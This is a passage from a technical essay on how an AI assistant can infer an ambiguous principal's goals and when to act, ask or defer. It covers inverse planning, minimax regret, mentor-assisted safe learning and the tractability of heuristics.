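with the divergence measured in natural logarithms. This follows because the best-fitting weights have to fit at least as well as the true ones. If they were far from the true weights, the curvature would make the true weights fit much worse, but the true weights can't fit very badly when the model is nearly right.

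In the folder example, opening Finance was worth 2 more than opening Travel, so under the model a principal who wants Taxes opens Finance 88% of the time. If extra distraction lowers this to 86%, the assistant infers a difference of 1.82, an error of 0.18, which is just within the bound of 0.19. For a choice between two options, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. It is about 0.1 here but a millionth or less in the archive example, so the bound there is too loose to be useful.

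In practice, an assistant can learn fairly safely from choices between two options when the principal often picks each one. It should be much more careful about inferring how bad an action is from how rarely the principal takes it. This is a problem because the actions people almost never take include the most harmful ones.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have worked out which modelling errors are harmless. A wrong $\beta$ is one of them. If the true value is 3 and the assistant assumes 1, it infers a reward three times too large, which ranks all policies in the same order. The scale still matters if the assistant must weigh the reward against something measured separately, such as the burden of interrupting the principal. More generally, an assistant that assumes noisy rationality can still find the best policy if the principal's most frequent action is always the best one. The principal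 who opens Travel first out of habit violates this condition.

If the assistant assumes the wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, the reward it infers can be wrong by any amount. Suppose the principal discounts by 0.9 per step and the assistant assumes 0.95. In the example with two folders, A and B, the assistant will treat some shaping terms as neutral when they aren't. One such term is −9.5 for moving from A to B and 0.5 for each step spent in B. If the principal moves to B and stays there, the term totals 0 when discounted by 0.95, but −5 when discounted by 0.9. Multiplying the term by 100 makes the second total −500 and leaves the first at 0. The assistant can't learn from the principal's behaviour whether to include this term, so there is no limit on how wrong its inferred reward may be under the principal's real discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming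 the wrong transition probabilities causes the same kind of problem.

These proofs show what can go wrong, but a sensible rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the data could avoid the worst cases. Hong and colleagues also ran control tasks with simulated and human data, and the results agreed with their theory.

### Plans that are only partly worked out

Noisy rationality also makes inference take a lot of computation, because the assistant has to find the best policy for every possible goal before it can calculate how likely an action is. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the principal, like the assistant, plans only a limited way ahead.

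In their model, the principal searches for a plan until a randomly chosen budget runs out. With the main settings, the budget averages 38 situations. The principal then carries out the most promising partial plan and searches again when it ends or something unexpected happens. The assistant's method, sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), works as follows:

1. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan.
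2. After each observation, it extends only those plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation.
3. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the observation.
4. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it copies those and drops the rest.

SIPS can recognise a goal from a failed attempt. In one maze, each key opens one door and then disappears. A player who wants the blue gem uses a key to get closer to it without noticing that two more keys are needed, and gets stuck. SIPS still infers that the player wanted the blue gem, because a player who searched only briefly for a plan could easily have made that mistake.

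Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which assumed noisy rationality and computed a policy for every goal. They limited the computation spent on these policies. A second version of Bayesian IRL was given the whole recorded path in advance and concentrated its computation there, which a real assistant couldn't do. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and the average time per step.

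| Task | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, path known | Time: SIPS | Time: Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
| Doors and keys | 3 | about $10^5$ | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | about $10^5$ | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | about $10^{30}$ | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 s | 1,069 s |

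In the taxi task, where full planning is easy, SIPS was slower than ordinary Bayesian IRL and, at this point, less accurate. In the larger tasks, SIPS did far better. Bayesian IRL scored 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty, which is no better than guessing. But it did well once its computation was directed to the right parts of the problem, so its low scores came mainly from unfinished planning.

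This comparison favours SIPS in one way, because the imperfect players in the data followed exactly the model SIPS assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it on players who planned differently. In the spelling task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the players judged their progress with a cruder rule than SIPS assumes, partly because their behaviour was so erratic. With five real people, SIPS was right 73% of the time in the spelling task and 79% of the time in the maze. These losses were measured on a few small tasks, and there is no theorem on how much accuracy SIPS loses in general.

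### A shortlist of goals

SIPS still starts with a complete list of goals, and simulating a plan for every goal takes work proportional to the number of goals. With 800 goals, a search budget of 100 and 20 steps, this takes about 1.6 million search steps. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes a version that considers only a few goals at a time.

The test was a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown English word. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks. After each move, the method looks at the letters already stacked and proposes words that could complete them, using statistics about which letters tend to go together. It then checks whether someone spelling each word would plausibly have made the moves so far, and keeps only a fixed number of hypotheses. If a player has stacked "ink", "pink" is an obvious guess. If the player then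 puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely because the P is now harder to reach.

The researchers measured accuracy by the average probability that each method gave the true word over the course of a game:

| Method | All games | Games with uncommon words |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | 0.153 | 0.149 |
| Shortlist of 2 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| Shortlist of 10 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| 10 proposals, without checking the moves | 0.135 | 0.101 |
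| People | 0.139 | 0.119 |

A shortlist of ten words did better than considering every word. Exact inference gives the best predictions on average only if its assumptions are right, and the researchers had chosen the games by hand and tuned the model to match people's guesses. The proposals may have made up for some of the model's errors by favouring partly visible words. The approximation caused no measurable loss here, but the result doesn't show that shortlists are better in general.

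The method's main weakness is with uncommon words. With a shortlist of two hypotheses, it gave words such as "aft" and "chump" less probability than exact inference did. An assistant can't infer a goal it never considers, and it is most likely to miss unusual goals. Early guesses can also persist. In one game the true word was "mother", but the first few moves suggested "atom" or "custom", and both the people and the method with two hypotheses stuck with those words after the moves had begun to point elsewhere.

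The shortlist works because knowing some of a word's letters makes the rest much easier to guess. Kwisthout and colleagues would say that this is the structure one has to name. The folder puzzle lacks it, because knowing whether the principal wants one file may reveal nothing about the others until all the clauses are considered together.

### Learning to search

These methods infer the principal's goal but don't help achieve it. Choosing how to act on an uncertain inference is another hard problem. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, which trains a neural network to guide both inference and action. They tested it on a building task in the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps construct the building a principal has in mind without being told what it should look like.

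The task has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, far more than the six recipes that the exact method of Malik and colleagues handled. The entropy bound on refused suggestions would not help either, since it allows more than 1,300 refusals if all the goals are equally likely.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero also predicts what the principal will do next and how much reward each action will bring. The search uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions by the principal and the assistant. Placing a block that probably belongs in the building has a high predicted reward, so the assistant can plan without listing the possible complete buildings.

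Laidlaw and colleagues found that AssistanceZero did better than both model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without AssistanceZero's search, and imitation learning, which copies recorded behaviour. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions human participants needed to complete their buildings.

This is the strongest evidence so far that assistance games with enormous numbers of goals can be manageable in practice. It doesn't conflict with the hardness theorems, because buildings are highly regular. If someone has placed three stone blocks in a row at the edge of a floor, a fourth is a good guess. The number of possible goals is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to choose the next block.

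The method gives up any guarantee of how close it comes to the best assistant policy. Nobody can compute that policy for problems of this size, so the gap is unknown, and the experiments only measure the method's advantage over other methods. The method also depends on the simulated people it trained with, so it can inherit the errors of a simplified human model.

Training does much of the computation before the principal arrives. Van Rooij and colleagues consider whether evolution or learning might similarly have worked out people's answers in advance. They reply that people can deal with an unlimited number of new situations, so the answers could not all have been stored. A trained network likewise has to generalise from its examples, and it may do so badly for a principal who wants something unlike any building it trained on.

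Language models rely on the same kind of advance computation, with far broader training. Cheng Qian and colleagues tested them in 2025 with UserBench, a benchmark in which simulated users plan trips but reveal their preferences only gradually and indirectly. On average, the models' answers satisfied all of a user's wishes only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are probably out of date. They also don't show whether the models lacked evidence because they asked too few questions, or had enough evidence but failed to work out what the users' hints implied.

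## What should an assistant do while intent is still ambiguous?

No matter how an assistant infers what the principal wants, it will sometimes have to decide what to do before it is sure. It can act on its best guess, ask the principal, or fall back on a default such as leaving everything as it is.

### Guess, ask or leave it alone

Suppose a principal tells an assistant to clear out the old tax files, and the assistant isn't sure which files count as old. Clearing the right ones is worth 10, clearing the wrong ones loses 50, and the default of leaving them all alone is worth 0. If the assistant's guess is right with probability $p$, acting on it is worth

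$$10p - 50(1-p) = 60p - 50$$

on average. This is 4 at 90% confidence and −2 at 80%. Acting beats the default only if $p$ is above 5/6, or about 83%.

If the principal always gives a clear and correct answer, asking is worth $10 - c$, where $c$ is the penalty for interrupting. When the penalty is 1, asking is worth 9, and an assistant with 90% confidence should ask. If the principal is in a meeting and the penalty is 7, asking is worth 3, and the same assistant should act on its guess. At 80% confidence and a penalty of 12, acting and asking are both worth −2, so the assistant should leave the files alone. Asking is the best option when $c$ is below both 10 and $60(1-p)$.

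The default may also be the best option after the assistant has asked. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of its guess, there is only one alternative, and the principal gives the wrong answer one time in 20. An answer that confirms the guess raises its probability to 99.4%, but an answer that contradicts it raises the alternative's probability to only 68%, which is too low to justify deleting anything. After a contradicting answer, the assistant should leave the files alone or ask again.

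Doing nothing can also do harm. If the disk is about to fill up and leaving the files alone would lose 20, acting on the guess is better than doing nothing whenever $p$ is above 50%.

These calculations require a value for $p$. Finding one can be intractable, and it can depend on assumptions when behaviour doesn't determine the reward. Often the assistant can only narrow the principal's reward function to a region, such as the feasible set from inverse reinforcement learning.

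### Two kinds of caution

Suppose an assistant knows that a principal cares about either disk space or the safety of their files, but has no idea which. Making a backup is worth 10 if they care about safety and −1 if they care about space. Doing nothing is worth 0 in both cases.

The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. Here it picks doing nothing, whose worst case is 0, over making a backup, whose worst case is −1. The minimax regret rule compares each option with the best one for what the principal wants, and picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Doing nothing could lose 10 compared with making a backup, while making a backup could lose only 1 compared with doing nothing, so this rule picks the backup. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, prefer minimax regret because maximin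 is so conservative.

Minimax regret has an odd feature of its own. Suppose the assistant could also delete the archive, which would be worth 20 to a principal who needs space and −50 to one who cares about safety:

| Option | Cares about safety | Needs space | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a backup | 10 | −1 | −1 | 21 |
| Delete the archive | −50 | 20 | −50 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

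If the assistant has to pick one option, minimax regret now favours doing nothing. Deleting the archive is a terrible choice under this rule, but having it available changes how the other two options compare. Maximin still picks doing nothing.

### Why least regret is hard to find

Both rules also apply to policies that take many steps. Let $f$ list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and let $r$ list the corresponding rewards. The policy's expected total reward is $r \cdot f$, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the assistant knows only that $r$ lies in a region $\mathcal{R}$ with linear boundaries, maximin and minimax regret solve

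$$\max_f \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; r \cdot f \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_f \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \max_g \, r \cdot g - r \cdot f \Big)$$

where $g$ is the policy that would have been best for $r$.

Linear programming solves the first problem, which is especially simple if the assistant knows a separate range for each reward. Whatever the assistant does, the worst case is then that every reward takes the lowest value in its range, so the assistant can plan as if those values were the true rewards.

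*Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that the second problem is NP-hard. A policy's regret is largest when the things it neglects are valuable and the things it does are worthless, so each policy has its own worst case. Finding that worst case is difficult even for one fixed policy. The best achievable total, $\max_g r \cdot g$, is the highest of many linear functions of $r$, so it is convex, and a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the region. With separate ranges for 50 rewards, there are $2^{50}$ corners, or about $10^{15}$.

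Planning one step at a time doesn't help, because the worst-case reward could then change between steps, whereas the principal's reward function stays the same throughout (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*).

The problem is easier if the assistant can list the possible reward functions. With ten candidates, it can find the highest total reward achievable under each by ordinary planning. A single linear program then finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, provided the policy may choose actions at random. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that if the policy must always take the same action in the same state, the problem is NP-hard even for a finite list of MDPs. Their MDPs may differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards.

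Minimizing regret is also harder than finding a maximin policy when only the transition probabilities are uncertain. If these probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, standard methods find the maximin policy one step at a time. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing regret under the same kind of uncertainty is NP-hard and coNP-hard.

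Minimax regret becomes tractable if only a few policies are worth considering. Regan and Boutilier call a policy nondominated if it is the best one for at least one possible reward function. They give an algorithm that finds all such policies in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies. The assistant can then use linear programming to find the policy that minimizes maximum regret.

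In their experiments, the number of nondominated policies depended mainly on how many numbers in the reward function were unknown. When the reward depended on two features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from about 3 to 11. But with 64 states, increasing the number of unknowns from 2 to 8 raised the average from 2 to about 6,100, and finding them all took 22 hours on average. So an assistant may be able to compute a cautious policy for a large computer system if it is unsure about only two of the principal's priorities, yet be unable to compute one for a small system if it is unsure about everything.

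An approximate list of policies is often enough. Regan and Boutilier show in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that if, for each possible reward, the list contains a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, then the policy chosen using the list has worst-case regret within $2\epsilon$ of the minimum. In one set of tests, the first 500 policies reduced $\epsilon$ to less than 1% of its starting value.

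### Knowing when to stop asking

An assistant can use worst-case regret to decide when to stop asking questions. It stops once its current policy would lose no more than an acceptable amount, compared with the best policy, under any reward function that fits the answers.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on small random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards. Their program asked whether a particular reward was above some number, concentrating on states that its current policy or the worst-case alternative would visit often. It reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges for the unknown rewards then still had 68% of their original total width, so the program found the best policy without learning much about what the principal wanted. It had found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and used the remaining questions mainly to prove that the policy was good.

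Lutz and colleagues study an agent whose uncertainty disappears shortly before it has to act, but which can prepare only a few policies in advance. In all their benchmarks, preparing two policies instead of one reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. That suggests an assistant could do well by preparing two plans and asking the principal to choose between them. The experiments didn't involve people, though, and assumed the agent learns exactly which situation it is in.

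### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Over years of use, an assistant makes a huge number of decisions, and a tiny chance of disaster in each can add up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The mentor could be the principal. At each step $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ itself or asks and does what the mentor would do. Write $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ for the probability that the action causes no catastrophe at that step. The regret over $T$ steps is

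$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

This is the mentor's chance of completing every step safely minus the agent's chance. The agent never sees these probabilities, so it can only learn what is safe by asking.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, if the rate at which an agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

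To see why, suppose the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 32,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and learning the safe action in one section doesn't help in any other. The wrong action has at most a 1 in 64,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An assistant that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. Elsewhere it can only guess, so it makes nearly half a million mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2%.

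The assistant fails here because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that the result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. A class of rules such as "delete files older than a certain age" has a VC dimension of 1, because no age limit would delete the newer of two files and keep the older one. The proof also requires either that situations don't concentrate too heavily in a few places or that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

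The last assumption is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The assistant gives each candidate policy a weight and occasionally asks the mentor, at random times, to correct the weights. Otherwise it follows a policy picked according to the weights, but it also asks before taking any action the mentor hasn't taken in a similar enough situation.

With this method, the regret and the rate of asking both shrink to zero as the number of steps grows. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, and we leave out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

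$$\text{regret} \approx T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{questions} \approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

For a million decisions, this means about 100,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 720,000 when $n = 10$. The bound on regret for $n = 10$ is 0.5, which offers little reassurance. The guarantee is therefore practical only if a few features capture everything that matters for safety.

The method can also take too much computation, because its running time is at least proportional to the number of candidate policies it keeps. For a VC dimension of 5, a million steps and $n = 1$, the standard bound allows about $10^{28}$ candidates. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

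*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee of avoiding catastrophe to agents that also have to earn reward. In the paper's Heaven or Hell problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help or prior knowledge can't tell which is which. If the agent can ask a mentor for help, then under similar assumptions its average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the rate of asking falls to zero.

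Kosoy's delegating agent had a comparable guarantee, but only for finitely many states and hypotheses. The newer theorem allows infinitely many states, so the assistant doesn't have to see exactly the same situation twice. The number of features again has a large effect. With ten features, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

### The pessimistic agent

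An agent can keep a list of possible worlds and plan for the worst of the likely ones, rather than measure how similar situations are. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models (maximin).

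Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance the principal wants the whole archive deleted, a 26% chance they want only duplicate files deleted, and a 4% chance they want nothing deleted. With $\beta = 0.95$ it considers the first two possibilities and deletes only the duplicates, which is acceptable in both cases. With $\beta = 0.99$ it must also consider the third, so it deletes nothing.

An agent this cautious might never learn anything, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor. At each step, the agent picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If the mentor would do better under these models than the agent would in its worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor decides. The mentor also decides if the agent's worst case is zero, the lowest possible value.

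They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the deletion of a principal's only copy of a file. For any event in a chosen complexity class, some value of $\beta$ makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to tell the agent which event to avoid. But the mentor may still cause the event, and the theorem no longer applies once that happens.

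The agent's set of models must include the true one, and Cohen and Hutter allow this set to be so large that updating the models' probabilities is intractable. They describe this intractability as a tradeoff for the guarantee, and hope approximations will preserve most of the guarantee.

### Treating everything else as off limits

A simpler default is to change only what the principal has explicitly permitted. Zhang, Durfee and Singh build a planner on this rule in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. If an assistant's task is to publish a report, it may not rename a shared folder or overwrite a spreadsheet unless it knows the principal doesn't mind. When permission for some side effect would allow a better plan, the assistant can ask for it, and the paper gives a method for choosing questions to minimize worst-case regret.

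Sometimes every available plan has a side effect that the assistant is unsure about. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh study how to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose the assistant can publish the report either by renaming the folder, or by overwriting the spreadsheet and emailing a client. A single "yes" about the folder is enough to go ahead. To prove that neither plan is safe, the assistant needs a "no" about the folder and another about either the spreadsheet or the email.

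When many plans overlap, finding the smallest set of refusals that rules them all out is a version of set cover, which is NP-hard. The assistant can follow the default without solving this problem. If it asks about more side effects than necessary, it wastes the principal's time but does no damage.

### What language models do

Language-model agents face the same choice whenever an instruction leaves something out. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests them on incomplete versions of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software tasks. It examines separately whether models notice missing information, ask targeted questions, and use the answers. Both proprietary and open-weight models struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best ones may no longer struggle with this.

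The payoffs from the tax-file example show why noticing ambiguity matters. Suppose one instruction in five is ambiguous, and the assistant guesses those right half the time and always gets the clear ones right. Acting every time has an average payoff of 4. If each question lowers the payoff by 1, asking every time averages 9, and asking only about ambiguous instructions averages 9.8, which is hardly better. But if each question lowers the payoff by 7, asking every time averages 3, and asking only about ambiguous instructions averages 8.6. An assistant that can't recognise ambiguity can make up for it by always asking, but only if the principal doesn't mind the questions.

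Some developers are trying to train this skill directly. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information most affect whether a software task succeeds and which questions people are able to answer, then uses the results to design training objectives that teach a model to ask about things that matter. The study covers only a single round of questions. It also describes other approaches, including having the model ask when its estimated uncertainty is high and training it for both task success and a low burden on the user.

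### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec (27 October 2025) warns about an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". Checking which actions depend on those assumptions is a rough way to judge a question's value of information.

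An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec contained the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the guidelines, which OpenAI says users and developers can override. A company that runs a coding agent overnight could therefore tell it not to stop for questions.

Acting on a stated assumption can be a good substitute for asking when the principal can reverse the action. Suppose the assistant moves the old tax files to a separate folder and reports which ones it chose. A wrong guess might then lose only 2 instead of 50, because the principal can move the files back. At 80% confidence, the expected value of acting rises from −2 to 7.6. Acting is then better than asking whenever asking reduces the value by more than 2.4.

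Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic wants its model Claude to understand most situations well enough to work out any suitable rules itself. When a request is ambiguous, Claude would therefore have to judge how likely its guess is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether asking a question is worth the interruption.

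## Must such rules be built in?

An assistant can apply a rule such as "ask before deleting anything" without working out what the principal wants. One argument concludes that an assistant with limited computing power can't do without such rules:

1. Inferring exactly what a principal wants and planning exactly which questions to ask are both intractable.
2. Deciding how long to think about a request also takes computation.
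3. The assistant therefore needs rules for asking, and for falling back on a default, that it doesn't derive afresh for each request.

The first premise is true in the worst case but not for every principal. Exact inference is tractable if the principal has few goals with few possible values each, and so is exact planning of which questions to ask if the hidden facts form a chain. The premise therefore supports built-in rules much more for open-ended work than for narrow tasks.

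### Deciding how long to think

Conitzer and Sandholm test the second premise in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. In one of their problems, an agent divides its thinking time among several tasks and knows in advance how much each extra minute will improve each result. Suppose an assistant is improving several travel plans, and each plan needs some minutes of preparation before it gets any better. Choosing which plans to work on is then much like choosing which files to fit on a backup disk, and the problem is NP-complete.

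This result is weaker than it sounds. The problem is tractable if each extra minute on a task helps less than the one before. Without that condition, an assistant dividing 300 seconds among ten tasks, in whole seconds, can still find the best division with only about 450,000 comparisons. It finds the best use of every possible amount of time for the first task, then for the first two, and so on.

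Uncertainty about what the thinking will reveal makes the decision harder. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at one of three sites, and has time for two tests. It should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that even choosing the first option to evaluate is NP-hard in general. They also prove that planning a limited number of questions to identify the true situation is PSPACE-hard if the answers can be partly random.

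Deciding how much to plan isn't always much harder than planning, though. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that, for a common class of MDPs, it takes at most polynomially more time than running the planner. But the agent then has to decide how much time to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

This regress supports the second premise better than the hardness results do, because it arises however easy each decision is. At some level the assistant has to follow a procedure that it didn't choose by reasoning. But that procedure could be as general as "plan for two seconds, then do whatever looks best", which contains no special rule about asking or defaults.

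### What rules of thumb can't do

Even if an assistant needs rules, those rules won't enable it to perform the intractable task. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, criticize psychologists who describe a mental ability as an intractable task and then explain that ability by saying people use heuristics. A heuristic is a fast method that gives the wrong answer for some instances of the task. It can't explain how people get those instances right, so the psychologists should describe the easier task that people actually perform.

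Having several fast rules doesn't help. Suppose an assistant had ten for the folder puzzle, and whenever a list of wanted files fitted the record, at least one rule found such a list. The assistant could then solve an NP-hard problem quickly by running all ten and checking their answers. If P ≠ NP, no such set of rules exists, whether it has ten rules or any other fixed number.

A fast rule also can't always come close to the right list. If its answer were always within three files of a list that fits, the assistant could find that list by checking all 4.5 million lists within three files of the answer. The number of lists to check grows only as the cube of the number of files, so this method would also solve the problem in polynomial time.

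Accepting an imperfect answer may therefore leave a problem intractable, while restricting the situations can make even a perfect answer easy to find. If no folder in the puzzle contains more than two files, the assistant can find in polynomial time a list that fits the whole record, provided one exists. If no such list exists, finding the one that fits the most entries is NP-hard even with two-file folders. A developer can still build in a rule that solves an easier problem, but should then say which requests the rule is meant to handle.

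### Finding good rules

The most serious objection to the argument is that someone or something has to find the rules, and this search can also be intractable. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that people rely on an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics that suit their surroundings. To catch a ball, for example, they run so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) argues that this theory only moves the intractability into the process that fits the toolbox to its environment.

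Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, state the problem formally. An environment contains a set of situations $S$. In each situation $s$, certain events are present or absent, and some set $D(s)$ of actions is satisfactory. A heuristic is an ordered list of cues, each with an action, and a default at the end. An assistant might use this one:

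- If the file is from this year, leave it alone.
- Otherwise, if it is a duplicate, delete it.
- Otherwise, ask.

A toolbox $T$ contains one or more of these lists, and another list of cues that selects which one to use. Its score is the fraction of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action:

$$er(T) = \frac{|\{s \in S : T(s) \in D(s)\}|}{|S|}$$

The task is to find a toolbox that reaches a given minimum score, with limits on the number of lists and their length. Rich and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for every fixed minimum above zero.

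Suppose an assistant should ask in 300 risky situations and go ahead in one harmless situation. Each risky situation has a few warning signs, and the harmless one has none. A list of at most $k$ cues can handle them all only if it includes at least one warning sign from every risky situation. Otherwise, some risky situation matches the harmless one on every cue in the list. Finding $k$ such signs is the set cover problem, which also made it hard to choose questions about the 300 files. The proof by Rich and colleagues starts from the similar problem of picking $k$ people so that everyone else is a friend of at least one of them.

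The problem stays NP-hard even when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. A fast method for those cases would also solve the general problem, because one could run it on any environment and check whether the result reaches the minimum score.

Even if a developer already has a toolbox that works, finding a new one after the environment changes by a single event, situation or action is still NP-hard. If there were a fast method for such small changes, a developer could find a toolbox for any environment by building it up one piece at a time and using the method at each step. One new kind of request may therefore force the developer to rework all the rules.

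The theorem depends on some features of the problem that a developer may be able to avoid. In the example with warning signs, the limit on length makes the problem hard, because without it a list of all the warning signs would always work. Low minimum scores can also be easy to reach. If an assistant can only act, ask or do nothing, and at least one of these is satisfactory in every situation, then always choosing the option that is most often satisfactory scores at least a third.

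### Moving the work elsewhere

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, extend the result to two other theories of the mind. Resource rationality holds that people make the best use of limited computing power, and massive modularity holds that the mind consists entirely of specialized modules. Both, like the toolbox theory, assume that evolution produces a mind whose procedures are fast. For all three theories, finding a mind of the required kind that performs well enough is intractable.

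By contrast, evolution could easily find a mind that always searches for the action with the highest expected utility, because a short program can describe the search. But that program would take far too long to run. So either the process that builds the mind or the mind itself must do the hard computation. The same theorems apply if that process is learning or human design.

Gigerenzer's supporters could reply that evolution works by chance and may have been lucky. Rich and colleagues point out that random search has essentially the same limits as any other fast computation, on the usual assumption that P = BPP. Their 2019 paper adds that luck is a poor explanation, just as it would be for a coin that lands on tails 100 times in a row. The environment also keeps changing, so evolution would have had to be lucky repeatedly.

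Supporters could also point to the many heuristics that work well in practice. Rich and colleagues answer that researchers chose both the heuristics and the environments, so these examples don't show that evolution or learning would find such matches. *More Thumbs Than Rules* asks whether rationality might be an exaptation, a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. That would explain how people can have rules for tasks their ancestors never faced, such as predicting heart attacks. But people would still need to find out which old rule suits which new task.

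A better reply is that real environments may be much easier than the worst case. Rich and colleagues accept this, and ask the theory's supporters to name the features that make them easy. One such feature may be that very few cues matter. If a list uses three cues out of 100 and there are three actions, there are about 630 million possible lists, which a computer could test one by one. With ten cues there are about $10^{28}$, too many to test this way. The theory is therefore most defensible if its heuristics are as simple as its best-known examples.

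### Making the principal easier to read

Instead of giving the assistant better rules, one can change what it has to interpret. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki suggests that customs and norms make people easier to understand by making them more alike, which he calls mindshaping. Zeppi and Blokpoel tested this suggestion using the results on inverse planning for someone with several goals:

| Effect of custom | Possible source | Does it make inference tractable? |
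|---|---|---|
| People perform fewer actions | Ritual | No |
| People choose from fewer possible actions | Imitation | No |
| People pursue fewer goals at once | Habit | Only if each goal has few possible values |
| Actions are less ambiguous | Teaching and norms | Only if each goal has few possible values |
| People share the same goals | Similar minds | No, because the shared set can be huge |

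No known custom keeps the number of values per goal small, but a software designer can do so with a form. A travel form with three menus of five options allows only 125 combinations, so an assistant can consider them all. But a principal may want something the menus don't include.

### Correcting mistakes in conversation

An assistant could also use a crude rule and rely on the principal to correct it. People often do this. In recordings of 12 languages, listeners signalled that something was unclear about once every 1.4 minutes.

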